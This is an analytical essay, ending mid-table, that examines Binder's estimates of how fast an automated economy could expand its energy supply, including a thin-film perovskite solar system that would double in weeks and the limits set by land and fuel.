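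This works only if people can learn the remaining task quickly. A warehouse worker can't become a nuclear safety inspector in a month. It also fails when the task takes a fixed amount of time. If a public hearing for a new power line takes two years, extra officials could hold more hearings at once but couldn't shorten any of them. Like a long construction delay, this would slow growth without stopping it.

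Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* takes the middle position that automating most tasks within about ten years could cause a short surge of very fast growth, even if some work still needs people. This fits Binder's arithmetic, in which a 20-fold expansion comes before the labour shortage.

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Jones and Tonetti study the value of everything the economy produces, including health care, teaching and other services that may depend on people for a long time. Binder measures physical output. Power plants and solar panels could multiply while the total value of output grew much more slowly, because abundant goods would become cheap. Weak links in services would therefore do little to slow energy supply, unlike those in construction, inspection or permits, which would slow it directly.

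### Possible growth and likely growth

In September 2026, Vasco Grilo shared Forethought's interview with Binder on the Effective Altruism Forum and commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives us very little information about how likely it is. That is true of the growth calculations, in which Binder assumes full automation and reinvestment.

Binder argues that competition makes rapid growth likely. If two countries of equal size could both grow at 80% a year, but one reinvested everything and the other only half, the first would produce about twice as much after two years. He expects the profits and military advantages of rapid growth to be so large that some government would always allow it, even if most tried to prevent it.

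Competition gives governments a strong reason to expand, but not necessarily at the maximum rate. A country in an arms race has to spend part of its output on weapons instead of expansion. Power plants and factories on this scale would also be hard to hide, and rivals could respond by refusing to sell the country chips or machine tools. If such pressures left half of net output for expansion, the solar economy with delays would grow at about 20% a year and double its energy supply in three and a half years.

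## The first doubling: moving from today's economy to fast growth

Binder's growth rates apply to an economy that already consists mostly of mines, steel mills, machine shops and power plants. Today, Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out buildings and equipment. Past war economies could expand arms production by moving people out of shops and restaurants. In an automated economy labour isn't scarce, so closing a restaurant would free only its building, its ovens and some electricity, which would be of little use for building turbines.

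In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates that US energy supply would take roughly four to five years to double after full automation. The next doubling would take about half as long.

### A small automated sector in a large economy

Suppose investors build a fully automated sector that reinvests all its output and grows at a rate *g*. The old economy produces a constant *Y* a year and gives the new sector a share *s* of it. The new sector's capital *K* then grows by

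*K*′ = *gK* + *sY*.

Starting from nothing, it reaches *K* = (*sY*/*g*) × (e^(*gt*) − 1) after *t* years. If each unit of yearly output needs *v* units of capital, the new sector matches the old economy when *K* equals *vY*, which happens after

*t* = ln(1 + *gv*/*s*)/*g* years.

About 13% of US GDP goes into structures, equipment and housing, and Binder treats this as a rough upper bound on *s*. He finds that output doubles in about five years at that share, and still doubles in about twelve years at 0.1% of GDP. The table sets *v* at 3 years, which is roughly right for the US and gives results close to his.

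| Share of output invested, *s* | *g* = 40% a year | *g* = 60% | *g* = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 5.8 years | 4.5 years | 3.7 years |
| 1% | 12 years | 8.7 years | 6.9 years |
| 0.1% | 18 years | 12 years | 9.7 years |

The share *s* has a limited effect because the new sector soon supplies most of its own investment. Halving *s* adds a delay of at most one of the sector's doubling times, or 14 months when *g* is 60%. An economy that runs on solar power and batteries and has to wait for construction would grow at close to the rate in the 40% column.

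The formula underestimates growth by setting *v* at 3 years. A sector that grows at 60% a year by reinvesting its own output must produce 0.6 units of net output a year for each unit of capital, so it needs capital worth only 1.7 years of output. With that value, it would match the old economy after 3.6 years. Setting *s* at 13% has the opposite effect, because much of that investment pays for houses or replaces old equipment, and the old economy would run down if investors diverted all of it.

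A constant *g* also requires output to rise in exact proportion to capital. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* objects that models of explosive growth depend on this "knife edge" condition, since even slightly diminishing returns eventually slow growth. The objection matters little for the first doubling. If output rose with capital to the power of 0.9, doubling the capital stock would lower output per unit of capital by only 7%, while ten doublings would halve it.

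### What the planner chooses

Binder's main model divides the US economy into 71 industries, all directed by one hypothetical planner. At each moment the planner decides how much of each industry's capacity to use and how much new capacity to build. No industry can produce more than its equipment allows. New capacity can be built only from the output left after industries have bought their supplies, replaced worn-out equipment and met consumer demand.

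Binder holds consumption at its present level, so living standards don't fall. He also holds net exports constant, which means American factories must make all the additional machines.

A planner's goal has little effect on what the planner should build first if the goal is far enough away. According to the turnpike theorem, a result from the 1950s, even a planner who wanted as many shoes as possible twenty years from now should first build up the mix of industries that grows fastest, and build shoe factories only near the end.

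In the model, machinery and metal production double within months, construction takes somewhat longer, and utilities take longest. The utilities category in the US accounts is mostly electricity but also covers piped gas and water. Binder uses it as a proxy for the size of the economy because every industry needs energy. Machine shops can double quickly because they start from such a small share of output that the rest of the economy can easily supply what they need. Electricity generation takes longer because it is already large, households use much of it, and each new plant needs a lot of capital.

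| Case | Long-run growth | Utilities double | Quadruple | Grow eightfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour, usual hours | 57% a year | 4.1 years | 5.8 years | 7.2 years |
| Robots and computing at their estimated cost, usual hours | 53% | 4.3 years | 6.2 years | 7.7 years |
| The same, at emergency utilization | 71% | 2.4 years | 3.8 years | 4.9 years |

These times assume that new equipment works as soon as factories make it. By the third doubling, the economy has nearly reached its best mix of industries, and growth is close to the long-run rate.

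Running plants for longer hours shortens the first doubling far more than free labour does. It raises long-run growth by a third, which by itself would cut the first doubling from 4.3 years to about 3.2. The further drop to 2.4 years probably comes from existing plants producing more before any new ones are built. The US power system could only partly do this. Many gas plants stand idle for part of the day, but nuclear plants already run almost all the time and solar farms can't run at night.

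The number of robots does not limit the planner much. At emergency utilization, the number rises from almost zero to 20 million in about four years and to hundreds of millions by the eighth year. Binder compares this with a 2025 Epoch AI estimate that factories could plausibly make 5 to 15 million humanoid robots a year by 2030 if demand surged.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also expects a rapid start. It assumes that a robot doing a $50,000-a-year job could earn its owner at least $250,000 a year, so outside investment would be plentiful and only the speed of robot production would limit early growth. The number of robots could then double in months, but that would not double the power supply. At 1 kW each, 20 million robots would draw 20 GW, about 4% of average US electricity output.

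Scrapping buildings and equipment that the old economy no longer needs would do little to speed up growth. The US has roughly $50 trillion of buildings and equipment, much of it in housing, offices, shops and hospitals. When Binder let the planner scrap some of this and reuse the parts, the first doubling came at most a few months sooner, even with an unrealistically high recovery rate. The gain is small because people still use most of these buildings, and a house contains little that a factory needs.

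Postponing purchases of durable goods, such as cars, also made almost no difference, but Binder may have understated the effect. He counts these goods as less than 2% of consumption, but they make up about a tenth of consumer spending in official US figures, which include imports and retailers' margins.

### Delays and saving

The next table adds construction delays and a ceiling on the share of output invested, and assumes emergency utilization throughout. Each cell gives the time utilities take to double, followed by the time they take to quadruple.

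| Most that the economy invests | No delay | Half-year delay | One-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% of output or more | 2.4 / 3.8 years | 4.1 / 6.0 years | 5.6 / 7.8 years |
| 50% | 2.6 / 4.5 years | 4.3 / 6.6 years | 5.8 / 8.4 years |
| 30% | 3.8 / 6.6 years | 5.3 / 8.5 years | 6.7 / over 10 years |

A one-year delay lengthens the first doubling by about three years, because the transition needs several generations of equipment and each has to wait for the one before. Machine shops must first make more machine tools, which equip factories to make the generators and boilers for new power plants. With Binder's delays of six months for structures and about one month for equipment, the average delay is 0.3 to 0.5 years, which puts the first doubling at around four years when saving is high.

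Investing more than about 70% of output doesn't shorten the first doubling any further, because the industries that make machines can't expand any faster. Investing half would lengthen it by only two or three months. If the economy kept consuming 80% of its output, roughly as Americans do now, the first doubling would take just under six years even without construction delays.

Binder also tested what happens if people's consumption grows every year. He had to keep it constant for the first year because several industries already sell their whole surplus to consumers and have nothing left for expansion. Even when consumption grew rapidly after that, utilities doubled in about 3.2 years without construction delays, compared with 2.4 years when consumption never grew.

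### What would lengthen or shorten the transition

Permits and order backlogs are probably the largest source of error in the four-to-five-year estimate. The model includes neither, but buyers of large gas turbines already wait three to five years. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the time to the first doubling increases roughly in proportion to the delay. If the average delay were two years, extrapolating this relationship would give a first doubling time of about nine years with half of output invested. A government could waive permits in an emergency, but building a foundry for turbine blades would still take time.

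A real economy also has no planner who knows the whole future. Binder expects investors to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, which would raise the prices of physical goods at first and lead owners to restart idle factories. High prices would move resources roughly where the planner would send them. But a planner orders machine tools years before the factories that need them exist, while a private toolmaker has to guess whether those orders will come. The turbine makers' caution after two busts suggests that many suppliers would expand late.

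The model also assumes that machines can do every job from the first day. In online comments, Binder (posting as djbinder) says he assumes the research needed to create AI and robot workers is complete. He accepts that growth could be considerably slower if computing costs were a thousand times higher than he assumes, but he expects those costs to fall quickly. Early robot crews would also still be learning to build, so the first plants would take longer than later ones.

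These times also assume mostly fossil energy, and a solar build-out would take longer. In the simple formula, lowering *g* from 60% to 40% adds 1.3 years to the first doubling.

Several other assumptions make the estimate too long:

- **The starting point.** The transition begins with the 2017 economy. If automation arrives gradually, companies will have built many robot factories and power plants before machines can do every job.
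- **No work in progress.** When Binder adds a delay, no new capacity arrives until the first delay has passed. Real economies always have some power plants and factories close to completion.
- **Fixed production methods.** The faster methods in the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* would shorten the transition too.
- **No extra imports.** The US could buy more machines and solar panels abroad. This would speed up growth in one country, but the world as a whole has nowhere to import from.

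US data may also be a poor guide to China, which invests about twice as large a share of its output as the US does. China would have less restructuring to do, and with equally capable robots and AI it could probably double its energy supply sooner than the US model implies.

Binder does not estimate the combined effect of these errors. Four to five years seems reasonable for the first doubling if the government treats expansion as an emergency and begins preparing before full automation. With ordinary permitting and today's order books, six to nine years is more plausible.

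### Comparison with the fastest national growth

Doubling in four to five years means growing by 15% to 19% a year. South Korea's electricity supply grew by about 13% a year for four decades, and China's by 12% a year in its fastest decade. Growth during the first doubling would therefore exceed these record rates by a fairly modest margin, even with free labour and very high investment.

The first doubling would still take an enormous amount of equipment. The US generates roughly 4,400 TWh a year, so doubling that in four and a half years would mean adding nearly 1,000 TWh every year, about twice what China added in 2025. Meeting that increase with gas plants running at 60% of capacity would take about 190 GW of new turbines a year, well above the 110–120 GW that Siemens Energy expects the whole world to install.

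Doubling the US electricity supply with solar power would take around 900 GW of new panels a year at the world's average yield. Existing panel factories could make that many, though most of them are in China, and the US would also need a vast number of batteries. Doubling the world's electricity supply in the same time would take more than 6,000 GW of panels a year, about six times what the factories can produce.

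Growth would also start slowly within the first doubling and be fastest at the end. With half of output invested and a half-year delay, the second doubling would take 2.3 years, a growth rate of 35% a year. That is nearly three times South Korea's rate, in a power system that started out more than two thousand times larger than South Korea's was in 1961.

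## A solar power system designed to reproduce quickly

Binder assumed solar farms much like today's when he estimated that a solar-powered economy would take closer to two years than one to double. Such farms take 19 months to generate as much energy as was used to build them. In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he estimates that decades of engineering aimed at fast growth could cut this to about ten days. With the factories that make the parts included, the power system could double every 16 days.

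No one has built such a system. The calculation also covers only energy, so the rest of the economy could still keep growth well below this rate.

### A plastic film instead of a panel

An ordinary silicon panel weighs about 11 kg per square metre. Most of that is glass and an aluminium frame, which protect the cells for 25 years or more. Binder replaces the panel with a plastic film that weighs 100 grams per square metre and is less than a tenth of a millimetre thick. Robots would unroll it over the ground, much as farmers lay plastic sheeting over soil, and pin it down with steel staples.

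The film generates electricity in two layers of perovskite, a family of crystals that absorb light so strongly that a layer half a micrometre thick captures about 99% of the light it can use. The upper layer absorbs visible light, and the lower one absorbs the near-infrared light that passes through. Plastic sheets hold the layers together and account for about half of the film's embodied energy. Coatings of aluminium oxide, which keep out moisture, account for another 30%, and the perovskite for only 7%.

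Most of the saving comes from using less material. The energy needed to make a kilogram varies by roughly a factor of ten across most solid materials, but layer thickness can vary by a factor of thousands.

A sunny site receives about 200 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night. Binder assumes that the film converts 25% of this to electricity and that dust, heat and wiring losses then take a fifth of the output. That leaves 40 watts. Making a square metre of film takes 4.08 megajoules (MJ, millions of joules), so the energy cost of each watt is

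4.08 MJ ÷ 40 W = 0.10 MJ per watt.

One watt delivers 0.086 MJ a day, so the film repays its energy in 1.2 days.

### Cables, batteries and a power line

Copper cables carry the current to a converter in the middle of each hectare, which raises the voltage from 1,500 volts to the hundreds of thousands needed for long-distance transmission. The best converters today use silicon carbide chips. Binder uses plain silicon because silicon carbide crystals grow too slowly for a system that doubles in weeks, although this requires an iron core 2.7 times heavier. Batteries store power for the night, and aluminium wires on steel towers carry it 1,000 km to the factories.

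The table divides the payback time among these parts. Masses are approximate.

| Part | Mass per kilowatt delivered | Payback time |
|---|---|---|
| Solar film | 4 kg | 1.8 days |
| Collection cables and converters | 2 kg | 0.8 days |
| Iron-air batteries | 29 kg | 2.0 days |
| Power line, 1,000 km | 18 kg | 5.8 days |
| **Whole system** | **53 kg** | **10.4 days** |

The film takes 1.8 days here instead of 1.2 because the batteries and the line lose some of its output, so delivering the same power takes 50% more film. The whole system requires 0.90 MJ per watt.

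More than half of the payback time comes from the line, so the distance between solar fields and factories matters more than any property of the film. The payback time falls to 4.3 days if the factories are next to the field and rises to 28 days if they are 3,000 km away.

Leaving out the batteries shortens the payback time only when power is sent over short distances. Without batteries, the payback time is 1.7 days beside the solar field but 12.3 days at 1,000 km, because the line must carry a day's energy in a few hours around noon. Resistive losses rise with the square of the current, so limiting them takes about 2.5 times as much conductor as with batteries.

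### Why one year is long enough

In a fleet that doubles every 16 days, the average panel is only 23 days old, and the energy a panel generates after its first three months adds only about 2% to its discounted return. Extending a panel's life from one year to 25 would therefore add almost nothing to that return.

Making the system durable, on the other hand, would take a lot of energy. If the film were covered with glass 2 mm thick, each square metre of glass would weigh 5 kg and take about 75 MJ to make, at a typical 15 MJ per kilogram. This would add 33 days to the payback time of the whole system, quadrupling it.

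If storms and faults destroyed panels at random after an average of three months, much sooner than planned, Binder's equations would give a growth rate only a few per cent lower, because replacing film takes little energy.

The short life isn't especially wasteful once growth ends. A system that lasts a year and generates the energy used to build it in 10.4 days has an EROI of 35, which is better than most estimates for today's solar panels. A fleet of constant size would use about 3% of its output to replace itself. It would also need robots to lift, recycle and re-lay all the film every year, so nobody would ever choose this design in an economy where labour is expensive.

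### Counting the factories

The 10.4 days cover the energy needed to produce and install the system, but not the energy needed to build the smelters, factories and trucks that do this work. That energy is ordinarily spread over decades of output, but it can't be in a fast-growing economy, because most of the factories are new.

Suppose that making one unit of a product takes an amount of energy *ε*, and that the machine that makes it took an amount *E* to build and produces *r* units a day. If the economy grows at a rate *g* per day, the average machine is 1/*g* days old and has made *r*/*g* units so far. Its share of the energy per unit is therefore *Eg*/*r*, and each unit costs

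*ε* + *Eg*/*r* = *ε* × (1 + *gb*).

Here *b* = *E*/(*rε*) is the machine's breakeven time, which is how long it takes to process as much energy as it took to build. For example, an aluminium smelting cell takes about 2.6 million MJ to build and makes 810 tonnes of metal a year. That metal embodies 62 million MJ, so the cell breaks even after 16 days.

Binder estimated breakeven times for 36 processes. Multiplying each one by the direct energy of its process, in days of payback, and adding the results gives 154. The payback time *T* therefore rises with growth:

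*T* = 10.4 + 154*g* days.

Growth can't exceed 1/*T*, which gives

154*g*² + 10.4*g* = 1.

The solution is *g* = 0.054 per day, which means the system doubles every 13 days. If the factories required no energy, it could double in about a week.

The table shows some of the largest contributions, along with breakeven times that Binder calculated for similar US industries in 2017.

| Process | Direct energy, days of payback | Breakeven time in the design | Similar industry today |
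|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminium smelting | 2.97 | 16 days | 38 days |
| Making transmission towers | 0.37 | 78 days | 84 days |
| Making silicon power chips | 0.12 | 151 days | 235 days |
| Copper smelting and refining | 0.38 | 21 days | 72 days |
| Final delivery by truck | 0.18 | 38 days | 732 days |
| Installing the system | 0.03 | 242 days | 68 days |

Most of the planned factories are lighter than today's by a factor of between one and six. Trucks are the main exception, partly because today's trucks spend much of their time parked. When Binder repeated the calculation with the capital that American industry actually uses, including its suppliers' capital, the system doubled in 32 days. Lighter factories therefore speed up growth, but the system can double within weeks without them.

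Delays in producing and installing the system and in building its factories lengthen the doubling time only from 13 to 16 days. Robots working with no waiting time could turn most raw materials into parts within hours. Refining copper or nickel by electrolysis takes a week, because faster plating produces a rough deposit, but these metals account for little of the energy used to build the system. For most of that energy, the main delay is a day or two for installation, including the wait for sunrise. Binder estimates that building a factory would take two to three weeks, or up to five for furnaces that would crack if they heated up too fast.

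| Design | Payback time | Doubling time with factories | With delays too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factories beside the field, no batteries | 1.7 days | 6.7 days | 9 days |
| Factories beside the field, batteries | 4.3 days | 7.3 days | 10 days |
| 1,000 km line, no batteries | 12.3 days | 19 days | 23 days |
| 1,000 km line, batteries | 10.4 days | 13 days | 16 days |

Two to three weeks is very fast for building a factory. Even Tesla's Shanghai plant took 168 days. If every plant in the design with batteries and a 1,000 km line took six months to build, the same method would give a doubling time of about 33 days. If the plants also needed as much capital as industry uses today, the doubling time would be roughly two months. This last figure is more useful for anyone who doubts that factories could be so light and built so quickly. It is still less than a sixth of the roughly 13 months that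 the payback limit alone would allow today's solar farms.

### The thermodynamic floor on materials

The payback time depends on how much material the system contains and how much energy each kilogram takes to make. Thermodynamics sets a minimum for the energy per kilogram. Iron ore, for example, is mostly iron bound to oxygen, and any process that separates them must supply at least the difference in free energy between the ore and the products. For most materials this minimum is between a few MJ and a few tens of MJ per kilogram.

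| Material or part | Energy today, MJ per kg | Thermodynamic floor, MJ per kg |
|---|---|---|
| Aluminium | 76 | 29 |
| Steel | 13 | 6.6 |
| Polyethylene | 28 | 17.5 |
| Silicon power chips | 66 | 8 |
| Copper | 37 | below zero |
| Aluminium oxide coating | 200 | 0.02 |

The energy used to make bulk metals is already fairly close to the minimum possible. Today's figures overstate the gap because they count the fuel burned in power stations, much of whose energy is lost in generating electricity. Without those losses, the best iron and aluminium plants use no more than about twice the minimum, a ratio that decades of effort have hardly improved. Getting closer would require more elaborate equipment, which would suit a fast-growing economy poorly because the equipment also takes energy to build.

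The theoretical minimum energy needed to produce copper is below zero because its ores contain sulphur, which releases more energy when it reacts with oxygen than is needed to free the metal. Mines still use a lot of energy, since they dig and crush about 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of copper. Aluminium oxide already exists in nature, so almost all the energy used to make the coating goes into depositing it evenly on a film. Energy savings are easier to imagine in that step than in smelting.

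If every process ran at its floor, the system's payback time would fall from 10.4 to 3.4 days. That would be the limit for this list of materials, but a design that used less material could go lower.

Binder's energy figure for plastics, 28 MJ per kilogram, looks too low. Most databases give about 80 MJ because they include the energy in the oil that becomes the plastic, which Binder apparently leaves out. Using 80 MJ would add about a day and a half to the payback time, too little to change the conclusion.

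### Perovskites outdoors

Perovskites break down when exposed to moisture, heat and ultraviolet light, and few teams have tested full-size modules outdoors for a year. *Outdoor Measurements of Perovskite Modules* describes one such test by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which monitored two 0.72-square-metre modules in northern Italy from June 2024 to June 2025. One fell from about 15% efficiency to about 12%, while the other, from the same batch, fell below 7%, according to TaiyangNews' *Outdoor Performance Of Perovskite Modules*. The second module lost more than half its output in a year, which suggests the technology is not yet ready. Lead researcher Hanna Ellis told pv magazine that the result was promising but that the technology needs more independent tests.

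Other recent results are better. *Learnings from Long-Term Outdoor Monitoring of (Lab- and Industry-scale) Perovskite-Based Solar Cells* reports that six industrial-size modules combining perovskite with silicon ran stably for a year in Berlin. The Belgian research centre Imec (2025) reported that its test modules, which measured just 4 square centimetres, kept 78% of their efficiency after a year in Cyprus, whereas other perovskite modules retain that much for only weeks. But Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) monitored a small perovskite power station for three years and, in *Relevance of perovskite module outdoor ageing performance and indoor UV degradation trend*, still describe stability as a critical barrier to commercial use.

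Even the worse Italian module might be good enough for Binder's purpose. If its output fell steadily, it would have lost less than 4% by the age of 23 days, the average age of a panel in his fleet. A module that lasted only two or three weeks would be a problem.

These tests are weaker evidence about whether his film would work at all, because none of the teams tested two perovskite layers sealed in thin plastic. The lower layer would normally contain tin, which oxidises easily, so it depends on the moisture barrier having no holes over thousands of square kilometres. Makers of flexible electronics deposit such barriers slowly, one layer of atoms at a time, and Binder assumes a faster method. His 25% efficiency is also at the top of what he expects from modules, given a laboratory record of 28% for small cells. But an efficiency of 15% would add only 1.2 days to the film's share of the payback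 time.

An earlier attempt at solar power with a quick energy payback suggests some caution about moving from laboratory to factory. Espinosa, Hösel and colleagues (2012), in *Solar cells with one-day energy payback for the factories of the future*, proposed printed cells that avoid scarce elements and that factories could make at 1 GW a day. The world now installs about 1.8 GW of solar panels a day, but nearly all are conventional silicon. Buyers wanted panels that would last for decades and had no reason to pay for a fast energy payback.

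### Iron-air batteries

Storage is difficult for a fast-growing system because batteries store energy in chemical bonds much like those that hold their materials together. Making a battery therefore tends to take many times the energy it can store. Binder reduces this energy by using iron-air batteries made with iron ore, which is nearly free. Charging the battery turns iron compounds into metal, and discharging it lets the metal rust again. By his estimate, making the battery takes only 3.8 MJ for each MJ it can deliver. The first charge accounts for 1.4 MJ of that, because turning fresh ore into metal takes more energy than the battery returns in one discharge.

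Making one of today's lithium-ion batteries takes roughly 300 MJ of energy per MJ of storage capacity. The design stores about 12 hours of output, so lithium-ion cells would add about 150 days to the payback time and stretch the doubling time to nearly four months, even before counting factories. Cells designed to last one year would need less material, but Binder thinks they would still need about ten times as much as iron-air cells.

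Iron-air batteries are inefficient. A cell charges at about 1.55 volts and delivers only about 1.0 volt, which loses 35% of the energy, and other losses reduce the round-trip efficiency to about 55%. Lithium-ion batteries return 85–90%. The low efficiency is tolerable because solar film takes so little energy to make. Even if the efficiency were only 45%, the system would need about an eighth more film, cables and converters, which would add less than half a day to the payback time.

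The battery's durability and discharge speed are more doubtful. The catalyst in Binder's battery has lasted for hundreds of hours in tests but would have to last for a year of daily use. Form Energy, the best-known developer of iron-air batteries, designed its product to discharge over about 100 hours, while this system's battery would have to discharge overnight. Faster discharge requires larger electrodes. If they made the battery five times as energy-intensive to make, the payback time of the whole system would rise from 10.4 to about 18 days.

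Running the system without batteries is possible but awkward. A machine shop could stop at sunset, but the molten contents of an aluminium smelting cell freeze after several hours without power, so the smelters at least would need storage or another power supply at night.

### Wind, dust and hail

A film that weighs 100 grams per square metre is too light to stay in place in strong wind without anchors. A gust of 90 km/h has a pressure of about 375 newtons per square metre. The uplift on a sheet lying flat is far smaller, but even a tenth of that pressure would be nearly 40 times the film's weight. The design allows 11 grams of staples per square metre, but farmers usually bury the edges of their plastic sheeting, so a real system might need trenches or heavier anchors. These would mainly require more robot time, and a few hundred extra grams of steel per square metre would add only a day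 or two to the payback time.

Dust would settle on flat film, and little would wash off in a dry climate. Uncleaned panels in deserts commonly lose around half a per cent of their output each day, or about 11% in 23 days. Binder's allowance of 20% for all such losses may therefore be slightly low, but new film would replace or outnumber the dirty film within weeks. Drifting sand could also bury a whole field of film.

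Large hailstones would probably puncture the film and let water reach the perovskite. Replacing the film is cheaper than protecting it with glass if hail is rare enough. However, the perovskite contains one to two grams of lead per square metre of film. Torn film could leave that lead in the soil, so a government might reasonably forbid such a system near farms or water supplies.

### Which other industries would be slower

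Binder used the AI model Claude to help work out the design, size the lightest possible plant for each process, and estimate how long each plant would take to build. He advises against taking the precise figures too seriously. He is more confident about the order of magnitude, because the energy is spread over many materials and no single error would change the total much. That reasoning is fair for the film, but the line and the batteries make up three-quarters of the payback time. The repeat calculation with today's capital is better evidence than the estimates for the light plants, because it uses measured data for the factories.

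No step in the production chain takes longer than a week in his list, but silicon power chips currently spend more than a month in the factory. Correcting for this would add less than a day to the payback time, because making the chips takes so little energy. Computer chips are a much harder case. An advanced one takes about three months to make, which would be more than five doublings in an economy that doubled every 16 days. Anything invested at the start of production could otherwise have grown about 50-fold by the end.

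Some ordinary machinery would reproduce more slowly than the solar power system. Today's machine-tool industry has a payback time of 29 days, which by itself limits doubling to once every 20 days. Binder doubts that mining or smelting would slow growth much, but he thinks vehicles, robots and chips might, because they have long supply chains that are hard to analyse from physical principles.

By a rough calculation, an economy that adopted the new power system but otherwise kept today's machines would double every six months, compared with 17 months using today's solar farms. The system's payback time of 0.03 years, added to the 0.67 years that the machines need to copy themselves, gives growth of about 140% a year. Shortening the doubling time to a few weeks would require redesigning nearly everything else.

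The supply of robots could limit growth to a similar pace. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that robot factories using current technology could copy themselves about once a year, and they expect faster doubling only as the technology improves. A commenter on their essay argued that the energy needed to build solar-powered factories makes the minimum doubling time longer than they suppose. That objection is strong for today's solar farms but weak for a system that takes only ten days to generate the energy used to build it.

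### Earlier plans for self-reproducing industry

John von Neumann, whose growth model Binder uses, also worked out how a machine could copy itself. Such a machine seemed to need a complete description of itself, which would have to include a description of the description, and so on without end. In one of his models, the machine avoids this by first following an instruction tape to build a new body, then copying the tape into the new machine without interpreting it. But the model provides a "sea" of ready-made parts, so the machine never has to produce any.

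Making the parts is the hard problem in practice. Engineers call this the problem of closure. A system is closed if it can make every material, part and tool it needs. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) reports the results of a NASA summer study that tried to design a closed factory for the Moon. A 100-ton "seed" would land, mine the lunar soil and build more machinery until it could copy itself, with a target of one year per copy. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a 2004 survey by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, the team chose 100 tons partly because NASA could plausibly deliver that much, about the mass of four Apollo landers. The team also considered having people on Earth control the machines, so that the factory would not need to contain all the necessary knowledge.

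The *1980 Solar Power Satellite Program Review* (1980) describes another group's proposal for a smaller and faster system, a 37-ton lunar installation with a chemical plant, a machine shop and a launcher for sending material into space. The chemical plant would weigh six tons and process ten times its own mass in three months. The group estimated this would supply enough material for the machine shop to duplicate the main equipment in 90 days.

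In 1995 the physicists Klaus Lackner and Christopher Wendt proposed a system for deserts on Earth with much the same purpose as Binder's. They had been looking for a way to take carbon dioxide out of the air. According to Discover's *Robot, Build Thyself*, the machinery would have been too expensive to buy, so they decided it would have to build itself. Small robots called auxons would scrape up dirt, extract metals and silicon from it in electric furnaces, and make solar panels and more auxons. The colony would double every three to six months.

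Freitas and Merkle point out that Lackner and Wendt did not show that the auxons could make all their own parts. Their furnaces would also run at up to 2,300 °C and use hydrogen, which leaks easily at such temperatures and can explode in air. Other designers preferred to separate the elements with acid at lower temperatures. But Lackner and Wendt had good reason to rely on the ten most common elements in desert soil, because a system that needs a rare element has to process far more rock than it uses, which takes energy and slows growth. Binder's design needs some rarer elements, including copper, caesium and iodine.

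Closure is less urgent for a system on Earth, because its owners can buy missing parts from the rest of the economy. But once the system needs more than its suppliers can produce, it has to make its own lithography machines, bearings and sensors, or wait for them. Binder's 36 processes cover the power system and the energy needed for its factories, but not every part in every machine.

### Algae and duckweed

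Living things show that much faster solar-powered reproduction is physically possible. *Synechococcus* 7002, a single-celled organism that gets its energy from sunlight, typically doubles in less than two hours, according to PNNL (2016), a US government laboratory.

| System | Doubling time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| NASA lunar factory | 1 year | Design target |
| Lackner and Wendt's auxons | 3–6 months | Calculation |
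| Smaller lunar installation | 90 days | Calculation |
| Binder's solar power system | 16 days | Calculation, energy only |
| Duckweed | 2 days | Observed |
| *Synechococcus* 7002 | under 2 hours | Observed |

Cells can grow this fast partly because they are so thin. A layer of cells one micrometre deep weighs about a gram per square metre, a hundredth as much as Binder's film, so it takes little sunlight to build another layer. This advantage disappears as the culture thickens and the cells begin to shade one another. Cells also grow in water that carries dissolved nutrients to them, so they don't have to mine or transport anything.

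Binder argues that algae can't power an industrial economy because they don't generate electricity, form stable large structures or send energy over long distances. The point about structure is the weakest. Duckweed, a small floating plant with visible leaf-like bodies, can double its mass every two days, according to Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory. But Binder's system, unlike a plant, has to build 1,000 km of power line before it can grow, and that line takes more energy than any other part of the system.

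Advanced nanotechnology might reproduce as fast as living cells while supplying useful electricity. The same limits on batteries and wires would still apply, so Binder expects that a system that stored power overnight and sent it across a country would take weeks to double. If tiny machines could use the power where they generated it, the main limit would be the thickness of the solar layer, and he can't rule out energy supply doubling in several days.

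## Fuel, minerals, land and heat: how many doublings are left

An energy supply that doubled every few weeks would run out of land within months. Binder puts current world energy use at 18 TW, slightly less than the Energy Institute's figure. The Earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land, including Antarctica. If Binder's thin solar film covered all of it and delivered 40 watts per square metre, it would supply about 6,000 TW, which is 333 times current use, or 8.4 doublings.

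| Pace of growth | Time per doubling | Time from 18 TW to 6,000 TW |
|---|---|---|
| World energy supply in 2025 | 41 years | 340 years |
| Solar economy with construction delays | 1.7 years | 14 years |
| One doubling a year | 1 year | 8.4 years |
| Thin-film solar system | 16 days | about four and a half months |

An energy supply *E* growing at a rate *g* reaches a ceiling *M* after ln(*M*/*E*)/*g* years. Halving the growth rate doubles that time, but halving the ceiling shortens it by only one doubling time. An estimate of the ceiling can therefore be quite wrong without much changing the number of doublings left. Do the Math's *Galactic-Scale Energy* (2011) assumes that panels on all land turn 20% of the absorbed sunlight into power and gets 7,000 TW, a difference of a fifth of a doubling. Deserts make up about a third of the land, so panels there alone would still allow 6.8 doublings.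 The blog Reflective Disequilibrium estimates that panels on most of the Earth, including floating platforms at sea, could supply over a thousand times what people use now, or about ten doublings.

The number of doublings left depends more on the starting point. Most of the 18 TW is heat from fuels, and engines and power stations waste much of it. Electricity generation averages only 3.7 TW, which leaves 10.7 doublings, and solar power alone could double 14 times.

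### Oil, gas and coal

Fuels come from fixed stocks, which growth uses up. In *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, Nachtrieb and Smith (2026) calculate that if people use *D* a year and their use grows at a rate *g*, a stock *R* lasts for log₂(1 + *gR*/*D*) doublings of annual use. Faster growth gets more doublings out of the same stock because the economy spends less time at each level of use. The 1,500 billion barrels of oil that *The AI Industrial Explosion* counts as recoverable would run out before use doubled once if use grew by 2% a year, but would last for almost five doublings if use doubled every year.

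Wells can't deliver oil that fast, though. Large conventional fields seldom yield more than about a tenth of their remaining oil in a year. The last column of the table applies that limit to every fuel and assumes that use doubles each year until extraction reaches the limit.

| Fuel | Yearly use | Remaining | Doublings until the stock runs out | Doublings with the extraction limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
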